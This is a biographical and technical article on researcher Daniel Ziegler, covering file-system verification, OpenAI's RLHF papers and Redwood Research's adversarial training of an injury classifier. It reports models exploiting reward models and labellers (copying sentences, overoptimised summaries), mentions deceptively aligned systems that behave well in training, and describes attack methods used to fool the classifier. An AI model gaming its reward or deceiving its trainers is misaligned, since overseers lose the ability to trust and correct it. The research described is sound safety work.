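# Daniel M. Ziegler: career and research, from OpenAI's RLHF team to Redwood Research and after

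## From file-system proofs at MIT to a job at OpenAI

Daniel M. Ziegler is a research engineer who works on AI safety. He was joint first author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences. He later led the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, a research group in Berkeley, and then agent research at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In his first research, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he helped to prove that a file system would not lose data in a crash.

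METR's staff page, *Daniel Ziegler*, lists three years at OpenAI and two at Redwood but gives no calendar dates. In *PhD or programming?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours careers podcast, Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris (2018) that he had started at OpenAI in May. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) introduced him in August 2022 as the lead of Redwood's adversarial training team. The dates marked with an asterisk below are inferences from these sources.

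| Dates | Place | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Until June 2017 | MIT | Undergraduate, then Master of Engineering student; research on formal verification |
| Autumn 2017* | Stanford | Machine-learning PhD student; went on leave after two weeks |
| May 2018 to about 2021* | OpenAI | Research engineer on the safety team |
| About 2021 to 2023* | Redwood Research | Lead of the adversarial training team |
| From about 2023*, end date unclear | METR | Lead of agent research |

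METR now lists him as former staff. His page in the dblp bibliography includes papers up to March 2025 but still gives Redwood as his affiliation, so it doesn't show where he went after METR.

A language model is a system that is trained to predict text and can then write it. Fine-tuning is training such a model further for a particular task or behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error to get a high score, called the reward. In a video game the reward can be the points, but for most useful tasks nobody can write down a formula that captures everything people care about, and a capable system will exploit whatever the formula leaves out. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Ziegler told Wiblin in 2018 that it had two parts: giving the system the right objective, and making sure that it pursues the objective robustly, even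 on inputs chosen to make it fail. He worked mostly on objectives at OpenAI and on robustness at Redwood.

### FSCQ, a file system with a proof

A file system is the part of an operating system that writes data to disk and keeps track of where it is. Many of its operations change several places on the disk. To create a file, for example, it must mark an inode (the record that describes a file) as taken and enter the file's name in a directory. If the power fails between the two writes, the inode stays marked as taken with no name pointing to it. Developers find many such bugs through testing and tools that simulate crashes, but these methods cannot show that none remain.

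Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification. Earlier published proofs about file systems mostly covered simplified designs. Ziegler, then an undergraduate, remarked in R&D World's *Crash-tolerant Data Storage* (2015) that those proofs might well be correct, but that nobody could be sure any real file system matched them. In *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System*, Chen, Ziegler and colleagues (2015) solved this problem by writing both the file system and its proofs in the language of the proof assistant Coq. FSCQ was the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covered crashes.

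The usual way to specify a procedure, Hoare logic, takes two statements: a precondition that must hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition that will hold when it has finished. A crash breaks this scheme, because the procedure may stop halfway, where the postcondition is still false. The MIT team's extension, Crash Hoare logic, adds a crash condition, which describes every state the disk might be in at the moment the machine stops. For the simplest operation, writing a value *v* to disk address *a*, the specification comes to this:

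- Before: *a* holds ⟨*v₀*, *vs*⟩.
- After: *a* holds ⟨*v*, {*v₀*} ∪ *vs*⟩.
- At a crash: *a* holds one or the other.

The pairs are there because real disks delay and reorder writes. The first member is the latest value written, which a program gets when it reads the block. The second is the set of older values that the block might still hold after a crash. A "sync" command waits until the latest value is safely on the disk and then empties the set.

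FSCQ keeps a log to make a whole operation safe. It copies all the operation's changes into the log, waits for them to reach the disk, and writes a single commit record before changing the blocks themselves. After a restart, a recovery procedure looks for the commit record. If it finds one, it finishes the copying; otherwise it discards the log. The machine can crash again during recovery, so the team proved that recovery can start from any state in which it might crash, and can therefore run as many times as necessary. The team thus proved that an operation makes all its changes if it finishes, and that if a crash interrupts it, either all or none of its changes are in place after recovery.

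Most of the proof consists of showing that each step's postcondition implies the next step's precondition, and that each step's crash condition implies the crash condition of the whole procedure. The team wrote software that proves the easy implications automatically, which mattered because every change to the design meant redoing proofs.

FSCQ's proof rules out loops in the directory tree, log writes in the wrong order and integer overflows, all of which have caused trouble in real file systems. It does not rule out an "out of space" error on a disk with room left, because the specification allows one. FSCQ also did not support concurrent threads. Users had to trust the Haskell compiler and about 750 lines of handwritten Haskell, and to assume that a disk writes each sector whole or not at all. To check the unproved parts, Chen and colleagues recorded the disk writes of a small workload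 and built all 320 disk states that a crash could have left. After recovery these reduced to ten distinct outcomes, and manual inspection showed that all ten were acceptable.

Several researchers spent about a year and a half on FSCQ, mostly on specifications and proofs, and wrote some 31,000 lines of code and proof. By comparison, the xv6 file system, a teaching system with similar features, has about 3,000 lines of C.

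Ziegler is second of the paper's six authors. The first three names (Chen, Ziegler, Chajed) are not in alphabetical order, while the three professors who follow are, which suggests that the first three are listed by contribution. Second place is unusual for an undergraduate on such a well-regarded paper. It won a Best Paper Award at the 2015 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles and a Test of Time Award ten years later.

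### CoqGo, a compiler that proves its own output

FSCQ was slow, partly because of how its verified source was turned into a program a computer can run. Ziegler addressed this step in his master's thesis, *Compiling Gallina to Go for the FSCQ File System* (2017). The team had written FSCQ in Gallina, Coq's functional language, in which programs compute new values and never overwrite old ones. Coq can translate Gallina directly into Haskell and drop the proofs, a process called extraction. Extraction takes little effort, but it keeps the structure of the source, including its inefficiencies. Translated directly, a Coq bit string needs one object in memory for every bit. Programmers can substitute a better representation by hand, but only everywhere at once, so FSCQ had to represent a 64-bit number and a 4,096-byte disk block the same way. The program also copied an entire block to change one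 integer inside it.

The wait for the disk hides most of this on a hard drive, but the difference is visible on faster storage. In a test that created and wrote many small files, FSCQ had about two-fifths the throughput of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, on a fast solid-state drive, and a fifth on a disk simulated in memory.

Ziegler's compiler, CoqGo, translates Gallina into Go, a language in which programs can overwrite memory. Overwriting a value is dangerous because another part of the program may still use it. Ziegler therefore added an intermediate language, Go′, which allows only one reference to any changeable value.

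A proof-producing compiler generates a proof for each program it translates. This avoids having to prove that the compiler translates every program correctly, which is hard. The compiler may fail on some inputs, but whenever it succeeds, Coq has checked that the output behaves like the source.

CoqGo does this by treating compilation as proving a theorem with a hole where the Go′ program should be. The theorem states that this program, started with its variables in a given condition, has the same effects as the source and leaves the right result in the right variable. Suppose the source reads the disk block at address *a* and puts it at the front of a list *vs*. CoqGo declares a variable, *buf*, to carry the block from the first operation to the second, and splits the theorem into two smaller ones. For the first, getting block *a* into *buf*, a lemma that Ziegler had proved in advance supplies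 the code `DiskRead(&buf, a)`. For the second, another lemma supplies `vs = append(vs, buf)`, which adds the block at the end because CoqGo stores lists in reverse. Each piece of code comes with a lemma that proves it correct, so the proof is complete once no holes remain.

A significant part of CoqGo was joint work with Alex Konradi, who wrote most of the component that prints Go′ as ordinary Go. With the prototype they compiled about 30 of FSCQ's roughly 300 functions, enough for one system call, which looks up a file's attributes. The first Go version was far slower than the extracted Haskell, taking 68,000 processor cycles per call against 3,530. Most of that time went on initialising data structures that the program then overwrote, and removing the initialisation cut the count to 6,200. Marking cached disk blocks as unchangeable, so that the program no longer copied them at every access,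 cut it to 4,150. Reserving the right amount of memory in advance for lists of known length cut it to 2,850, 19% below the Haskell version. All this required changing only 40 lines of FSCQ's source.

The 19% figure applies to only one call in one benchmark. Haskell was still faster on a nearly identical call that returns only the file's size, because it evaluates lazily and never unpacked the other attributes. CoqGo also didn't reduce the amount of software that users have to trust, since the proof didn't cover the Go compiler or the printer. Ziegler acknowledged that a small change anywhere could break a compilation that had worked before, and that finding out took upwards of 15 minutes on eight logical cores. The thesis does establish that a modest amount of optimisation can make verified code much faster, provided the programmer has some control over the translation. The three optimisations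 together added about 140 lines of code and removed about as many.

### Two weeks at Stanford, six weeks of papers

Ziegler came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement about using one's time and money to do the most good. Near the end of his undergraduate degree, he was looking for a way to use computer science that would matter to the world, and he had become increasingly convinced that AI would soon have a huge impact, for good or ill. He first planned to do a PhD in machine learning. He applied to several top programmes and got into Stanford with practically no experience in the field; the research he could show was his work on FSCQ.

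He went on leave after two weeks. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had a lot of machine learning to catch up on before he could do useful research. His lack of a vision of his own for safety research probably mattered more. He expected to find incremental projects that "rhymed with AI safety", and doubted that any would make much difference.

During a couple of months off, he helped a little with a research project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and thought about using prediction markets to forecast AI. He had always liked building things, so he settled on research engineering and applied to OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was known for mathematical work on the foundations of rational agency.

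Ziegler prepared for the OpenAI interview for about six weeks. Dario Amodei, who led the safety team there, sent him a list of some fifty key papers in deep RL (reinforcement learning with neural networks) and told him to read them all and implement some. Josh Achiam, a member of the team, had compiled the list. Working with a friend, Ziegler read one or two papers a day and picked a handful to reproduce, in some weeks coding for twelve hours a day. A basic version of an algorithm typically took two days. Trying to match the published results took more than a week, and they still fell short. With one algorithm, PPO, they found that exactly how they prepared the frames of an Atari game affected the score more than real bugs in their code did. They lost another week to a function in the TensorFlow library that silently failed to pass on part of the training signal.

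MIRI and OpenAI both offered him a job. He had spent years on machine-checked proofs, and MIRI's aim of a formal theory of agents appealed to him. He chose OpenAI, though, because he wanted work that he could test by experiment right away, on the kinds of technique that seemed most likely to be used over the next couple of decades. The job also avoided the difficulty he had met at Stanford, because a research engineer could join an existing agenda and he only had to judge which one was the most promising.

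He was the safety team's first research engineer. He built and tested prototypes of ideas from researchers such as Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, which left them more time to think about the ideas. By autumn 2018, about four people on the team were starting to apply learning from human feedback to natural language. This project led to the 2019 paper.

Wiblin contrasted Ziegler's six weeks of reading with the four to seven years a PhD takes. The comparison overstates what the six weeks achieved. Ziegler learned enough machine learning in that time to pass an interview, though by his own account he "skated by" on some of the basics, and he had been learning how to do research since his second year at MIT. He also had advice from the head of the team he wanted to join, had a capable person to work with, and could afford to go without a job for months. Ziegler said he was partly lucky and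 expected that most people would need longer. He knew of good software engineers who had done trials with the safety team and found machine learning too much of a pain to continue.

Still, his example shows that in 2018 a strong programmer could join a leading safety team without a doctorate, because the interview tested the daily work of the job. Ziegler estimated that perhaps three-quarters of what a machine-learning researcher does is the same as what an engineer does. The other quarter is deciding what to work on, and he thought a PhD could make sense for learning that if someone already had questions to pursue. He saw his earlier research experience as a good sign for a move like his, though not a strict requirement, and advised anyone aiming for a top PhD programme to do research first, ideally in machine learning. After a few months at OpenAI, he thought he was much better prepared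 for a doctorate than when he had started one.

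## Training language models on human judgments at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2018, OpenAI's safety team had about six members. Most of its projects had involved one or two researchers, so the language project, with about four, was unusually large. Ziegler was mostly implementing other people's ideas, but he told Wiblin and Harris that he often made day-to-day decisions himself, such as which experiment to run next.

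### Rewards learned from comparisons

Ziegler was extending a year-old method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them any score. People watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning an estimated reward to every moment of a clip. If the rewards in clips A and B add up to *R*(A) and *R*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))]. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to give the odds that one beats the other.

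An RL algorithm then trained the system to maximise estimated reward, while people kept comparing new clips and the network kept updating. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the network that predicts people's choices is the reward model. Deep RL can need thousands of hours of practice, far more than people can score, but a reward model can score all of it. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' experience. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

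Ziegler called these toy tasks. Working with language would bring the team closer to tasks people cared about, and the team also needed language for its longer-term plans for scalable oversight, the problem of judging an AI system's work when people cannot easily evaluate it themselves. In amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, a person splits a hard question, such as "how good is this transit system design?", into smaller ones, such as "what will it cost?", and passes them to helpers, who can split them again. Models then learn to imitate the helpers, and eventually the whole process. In debate, a related proposal by Geoffrey Irving, models argue in front of a human judge.

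Christiano led the research for the 2017 paper, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed him to its board in 2026, says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led OpenAI's Reflection Team, which produced the 2020 paper described below. Christiano was leading the team by then, and the paper thanks Irving for guidance on earlier iterations. Nisan Stiennon was joint first author of the 2019 paper with Ziegler. dblp lists Stiennon and Christiano as co-authors of all three of Ziegler's human-feedback papers (2019, 2020 and 2021), and Irving as a co-author of only the 2019 paper. It also lists a 2024 paper that Christiano and Ziegler co-wrote after their time at OpenAI.

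### The 2019 paper, step by step

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a positive, happy way or a vividly descriptive one. In the other two, it summarised text, with Reddit posts in one task and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in the other.

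Labellers working through the company Scale AI read a prompt and four texts the model had written in response, then picked the best. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted during training. Showing four texts rather than two let labellers compare more texts for each prompt they read.

The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produces a single number, *r*, for each text. The team trained it to give the chosen text a high score relative to the other three:

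loss = −log [ exp(*r* of the chosen text) / sum of exp(*r*) over all four texts ]

If the chosen text scores 1 and the other three score 0, the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of *e* / (*e* + 3) = 0.475, and the loss is −log 0.475 = 0.744. If the chosen text scored 3, the probability would be 0.870 and the loss 0.139. The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would train the reward model to give the lowest scores to the texts labellers chose, so the omission is evidently a misprint, and the 2020 paper includes the sign.

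The third step was to train GPT-2 itself with PPO, one of the RL algorithms Ziegler had studied before his interview. PPO did not maximise *r* alone, but

*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ)

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With *r* = 1.5, β = 0.1 and a log ratio of 4, *R* is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. A log ratio of 4 means that the tuned model is about 55 times as likely as the original to write this text. A text with a score of only 1.3, but equally likely under both models, would earn more.

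The reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the tuned model's output in that range and preserves some variety. In the style tasks, the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers were judging only style. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

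The penalty only slows drift. In theory, the best tuned model gives each text a probability proportional to ρ × exp(*r*/β). At β = 0.1, a one-point higher score therefore multiplies a text's odds relative to another text by exp(10), or about 22,000. As the model drifts, the reward model has to judge texts less and less like its training data. To counter this, the team tried collecting labels "online", with labellers judging new output throughout training and the team refitting the reward model 19 times. In the simpler "offline" version, all labels came from the original model's texts.

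### Good results on style, suspicious ones on summaries

On the style tasks, after only 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Neither using 20,000 comparisons nor online collection clearly improved the results. For sentiment, the team also trained a model with an automatic reward from a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

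The team used up to 60,000 labels for summaries. Each figure below is the share of 1,024 posts or articles for which at least two of three labellers preferred the summary from the model trained online with 60,000 labels.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| RLHF with 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
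| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |

The paper's introduction says that on Reddit posts, the model trained online beat the one trained offline 71% of the time, but the results table gives 64%. Neither figure is very reliable, because training runs varied a good deal and repeating them with human labellers was expensive. Also on Reddit posts, the model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

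The last row worried Ziegler and colleagues because a 774-million-parameter model was very unlikely to write better summaries than people 96% of the time. They found that it mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preamble.

Copying helps accuracy because copied sentences usually stay true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. For the model that copied, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each for the untuned model. Training reinforced copying because the instructions told labellers to penalise made-up information but did not mention copying.

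However, accuracy alone does not explain why labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summary, 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. The researchers concluded that what the labellers were evaluating did not match the quality they wanted. A labeller can work fast by mainly checking whether sentences are copied from the source. In that case, a high win rate shows that the model has learned what labellers reward, which may not be what makes a good summary.

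The agreement rates fit this explanation. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%. Guessing would give 25%. The labellers may therefore have shared a standard that the researchers didn't, but the margins of error are wide, so the gap between 46% and 38% is only suggestive.

The paper also reports a bug, now a well-known cautionary tale, in which a code change reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of *R* would normally produce gibberish, because the KL penalty would become a bonus for drifting away from normal language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the penalty still worked as intended. The model therefore kept writing fluent English while it was trained to get the lowest possible score. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations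 very low, so the model soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

The paper marks Ziegler and Stiennon as equal contributors but does not list individual contributions. The work was original because Ziegler's team combined existing methods with a large pretrained model and tried them on several tasks. Christiano and colleagues had already learned rewards from comparisons, and the KL penalty followed work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Other groups had also trained language systems on human feedback, including one that worked on summaries at the same time.

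### Larger models: his part in GPT-3

Ziegler also helped build GPT-3, which was introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as the GPT-2 version he had fine-tuned, and it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. The paper's contribution statement lists Ziegler among seven people who "implemented the large-scale models, training infrastructure, and model-parallel strategies". Model parallelism means dividing one model among many processors, which is necessary when the model is too big for one.

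This was substantial engineering work, but he was one of 31 authors, and the statement credits others with the pre-training experiments, the research design and the discovery that language models could learn from examples in the prompt. He had a similar role in Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), whose statement lists him among six people who built, optimised and maintained the code for training large models. METR's staff page sums up his three years at OpenAI as "building RLHF and GPT-3", which is fair if "building" means making things work at scale rather than having the original idea.

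### Repairing the labels

The Reflection Team returned to Reddit posts with larger models and a better way of collecting judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries, then applied RLHF with the same formula for *R*, measuring drift from the fine-tuned model.

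The team gave up online collection, as the 2019 paper had recommended. When labelling, reward modelling and RL all ran at once, a bug in any of them broke the whole run, and a careless labeller's answers could enter training before anyone noticed. Instead, they collected labels in large batches and retrained the reward model on all the labels gathered so far before tuning the language model.

The researchers also got to know their labellers. They built a labelling website, trained each recruit on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers compared two summaries at a time. Before seeing the original post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

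On a subset of the comparisons, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because guessing between two summaries gives 50% agreement by chance. But labellers no longer agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other, as they had in 2019.

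Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better than both, though partly by writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered its score by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. These numbers are lower than the 96% of 2019 but much more believable. They aren't evidence that the model could write better summaries than a careful person, because the human summaries came from Reddit users, who often summarise their own posts badly.

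The models also did well on news articles, which they had not been trained to summarise. The larger one came close to a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its own summaries were about half as long.

Another experiment tested how far the reward model could be trusted. The team varied the KL penalty coefficient, β, to train a series of models optimised more or less strongly for the reward, and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the predicted reward kept rising, until the reward model's predictions were the opposite of what people preferred. The KL penalty was therefore still needed, even with better labels.

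Tuning the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the labels took thousands of hours. Because of the expense, Stiennon and colleagues couldn't test whether the same money would have been better spent paying people to write excellent summaries for the model to imitate.

Ziegler is listed fourth, but the first four names are in random order, according to a footnote, so his position does not indicate how much he contributed. The footnote does not list what each of the four did.

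### Summarising books nobody has time to read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used book summarization as a test case for scalable oversight, because a labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute but needs days to read a novel. They estimated that having people read whole books to write or judge summaries would cost more than 50 times as much per label.

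They solved this by dividing the task into steps. A program split each book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 200 passages in an average book. The model summarised each passage, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. At each step it also saw as many summaries of the preceding text as would fit. Labellers judged each step only against its immediate input, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues described this as a form of Christiano's amplification with a fixed way of dividing the question. Three years earlier, Ziegler had explained amplification to Wiblin and said it was beyond the machine learning of the day.

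For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020, too recent for the model to have seen in training, and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries. The best model, based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on over 15%. On average, its summaries were clearly worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

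Some of the errors came from dividing the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A slow build-up of resentment is even harder to capture, because each detail may be too small to include in a chapter summary. Mistakes also accumulated from one level to the next, and training on the whole tree of summaries worked no better than training on its first branch. The method made supervision practical, but labellers who saw only one step could approve a summary that was wrong about the book.

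The paper did help answer a question left open in 2020, whether comparisons are worth the expense of collecting them. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 human-written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 human-written summaries, and comparisons took a third as long to collect as summaries. With half as much data of each kind, the two approaches performed about equally. So comparisons seem to be worth collecting once a model is already fairly good.

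Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang were the main contributors. The contribution note lists Ziegler, Stiennon and Ryan Lowe as full-time contributors for most of the project but doesn't describe their tasks. It lists Christiano and Jan Leike as the project's managers.

### What became of the method

RLHF is now well established, and NIST, the US standards agency, calls it a "foundational technical AI safety technique". The harder problem of judging work that people can't easily check is still unsolved. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that the leading labs plan to combine training a model's character, having models help to supervise themselves, and monitoring them closely. He thought this could work, but pointed out that the evidence so far comes from models that are weaker than people in many ways. He and Dario Amodei had already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei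 expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it was scaled up, but Irving doubted that this would hold beyond human level.

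## Training for very high reliability at Redwood Research

Redwood Research was a very young nonprofit when Ziegler joined. In an October 2021 introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, it described its work as applied alignment research, which meant taking ideas for aligning AI systems and finding out how to make them work in practice. It had ten staff at the time. Nate Thomas was chief executive, and Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky sat with him on the board. In his 2022 interview with Filan, Ziegler said Redwood had about twelve technical staff, plus some interns, in two main teams. He ran the adversarial training team. The other team worked on interpretability, which means working out what a neural network is computing internally.

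Ziegler was on Redwood's full-time technical team by September 2021. Christiano, a former colleague from OpenAI, proposed the project that Ziegler's team took on.

### Oversight and high stakes

Ziegler explained the project to Filan by dividing alignment into two problems, a division he credited to Christiano. One is scalable oversight, the problem that the book summary work at OpenAI addressed. Filan's example was a robot hired as chief executive of Amazon. The company would want to reward decisions that raise its long-run profit, but it couldn't be sure which decisions those were.

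The other problem is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Suppose developers had a perfect but slow and expensive way to judge outputs. They might check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions the system would produce in use. If any one of those could cause a catastrophe, the system would have to get essentially all of them right without supervision. The goal of high-stakes reliability is to make a particular kind of serious failure extremely rare, even on inputs chosen to cause it.

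A deceptively aligned system, one that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, is partly a high-stakes problem and partly an oversight problem. Ziegler thought it was mainly a high-stakes problem, because a system could earn a perfect score throughout training and still fail later. But weak oversight would also make deception easier. He hoped that solving both problems would be enough to solve alignment, though not to remove every danger from AI. Redwood mostly left oversight to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose safety teams already covered it somewhat better.

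### A story writer that must not injure anyone

As their test case in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth. The fourth sentence must not describe anyone being injured. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, and the team originally hoped the system would never describe an injury.

In adversarial training, already a standard technique, researchers search for inputs on which a model fails and train the model on them. Most academic work on it dealt with image classifiers and with changes too small for people to notice in a picture. Ziegler's team let attackers write any text, but counted only one kind of failure.

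At MIT, Ziegler could specify a file system in logic. Nobody can do that for injuries in fiction, and he told Filan that this made the task more realistic. If a program could recognise every failure, researchers would be tempted to run it millions of times, and might rely on methods that don't work when a person has to do each check.

The system consisted of a generator and a classifier. The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned on fan fiction. The classifier, a model with 304 million parameters, estimated the chance that each new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, stopping after 100 attempts. This procedure is called rejection sampling.

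Harm counted as an injury if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. The sentence also failed if it made an injury already in the story worse than a reader would have expected. More than 100 people labelled texts using this definition, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels.

The first classifier, the baseline, learned from 166,210 labelled texts. Three rounds of adversarial training followed:

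- Contractors wrote texts on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a text if they thought it contained an injury and the score was below 5%. This gave 1,492 texts.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' texts, and people labelled the paraphrases that the classifier had accepted. Checking a text is much quicker than inventing one, so this round gave 12,514.
- Contractors edited existing texts with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how far they would lower it. This gave 4,904.

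After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the kinds of text collected so far. They removed one ordinary text for each adversarial text they added, so that a later classifier could not do better just because it had more data.

People initiated all the attacks. The team had tried training a language model to write texts that would fool the classifier, but the model often produced harmless texts that the classifier wrongly rejected, and its output had little variety. They also argued that this approach was unpromising because a model that knew better than the classifier which texts contained injuries would itself be the better classifier. Filan objected that an attacking model could still point people to the texts most worth labelling, and the new labels would add information. Ziegler agreed and said the argument had perhaps been a little overstated, but he still doubted that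 an attacker with the same knowledge as the classifier could produce failures reliably.

### Did the stories get worse?

A classifier that rejects everything lets no injuries through but is useless, so Ziegler's team measured how much the filter reduced story quality. This kind of loss is called an alignment tax, and a large one gives developers a reason to do less about safety.

People compared pairs of continuations, one filtered and one unfiltered. If filtering didn't make the continuations worse, the filtered one would win 50% of the time. For each classifier, the team chose the strictest threshold at which they could be reasonably confident that the filtered continuation would win at least 48% of the time. The thresholds were about 0.2%, so the system rejected any sentence to which the classifier assigned more than about a 1-in-500 chance of containing an injury.

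At these settings the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. The strict filter barely reduced the quality of the continuations: in a final check on 5,000 prompts, the filtered ones still won between 49.2% and 49.6% of the comparisons, depending on the classifier.

The task probably helped, because a story can go in many directions, so the system can throw away a good sentence and soon find another. Filan contrasted this with Go, where a player has to follow a narrow path to win. Ziegler guessed that on a task more like Go, a filter this conservative would carry a significant alignment tax.

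### From the classifier's misses to the system's failures

The classifier's miss rate is the share of sentences describing an injury that it accepts. The system's failure rate is the share of final outputs that describe an injury. These rates can be very different because the system keeps generating sentences until the classifier accepts one.

Take an invented classifier that misses 1% of injuries and passes every safe sentence. If a share *p* of the generator's continuations of a prompt are injurious, the sentences that pass are the safe ones, 1 − *p*, and the missed injuries, 0.01*p*. So

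failure rate = 0.01*p* / (1 − *p* + 0.01*p*)

For a quiet scene with *p* = 10%, this is 0.001 / 0.901, or 0.11%. For a sword fight with *p* = 95%, it is 0.0095 / 0.0595, or 16%. In the sword fight, the system draws about 17 sentences on average before one passes. Nearly all of them are injurious, and the classifier could mistakenly pass any of those.

This also makes the failure rate easy to mismeasure. Suppose half of all prompts are quiet scenes and half are sword fights, and testers label one random continuation of each. Only 1.1% of the continuations the classifier accepts will contain injuries, because so few of them come from sword fights. In use, though, nearly every prompt gets an output, and the system fails 8% of the time.

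Ziegler's team realised this after they had paid for labels on a large random test set. Labelling filtered outputs from all four classifiers would have taken four times as many labels, so they corrected the estimate instead. They generated 100 more continuations of each prompt to estimate the share the classifier accepted, then weighted each accepted sentence by the inverse of that share. In the invented example, the weights are 1.1 for a quiet scene and 16.8 for a sword fight, which brings the estimate back to 8%.

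### Rare by chance, quick to find on purpose

The test set had 100,033 texts, and 2,447 of them, or 2.4%, contained injuries. Ziegler and colleagues obtained these results for the first and last classifiers:

| | Baseline | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious texts missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failures of the filtered system | 3.0 in 100,000 | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
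| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Filtering made injuries about 800 times rarer, but the baseline had already achieved this before any adversarial training. The difference between 3.0 and 2.2 isn't meaningful, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 0 to 7.0 and from 0 to 5.6. The team thought the true uncertainty was probably larger still. With only two or three misses in the whole test, they could easily have overlooked a few more on dangerous prompts, which would have carried a lot of weight. The correction changed little, since the baseline's figure would have been about 2.8 without it.

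Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. The last classifier also caught most of the texts that contractors had written to fool earlier ones. Texts that fooled the last classifier worked nearly as well on earlier ones, which suggests that the training fixed weaknesses without creating many new ones.

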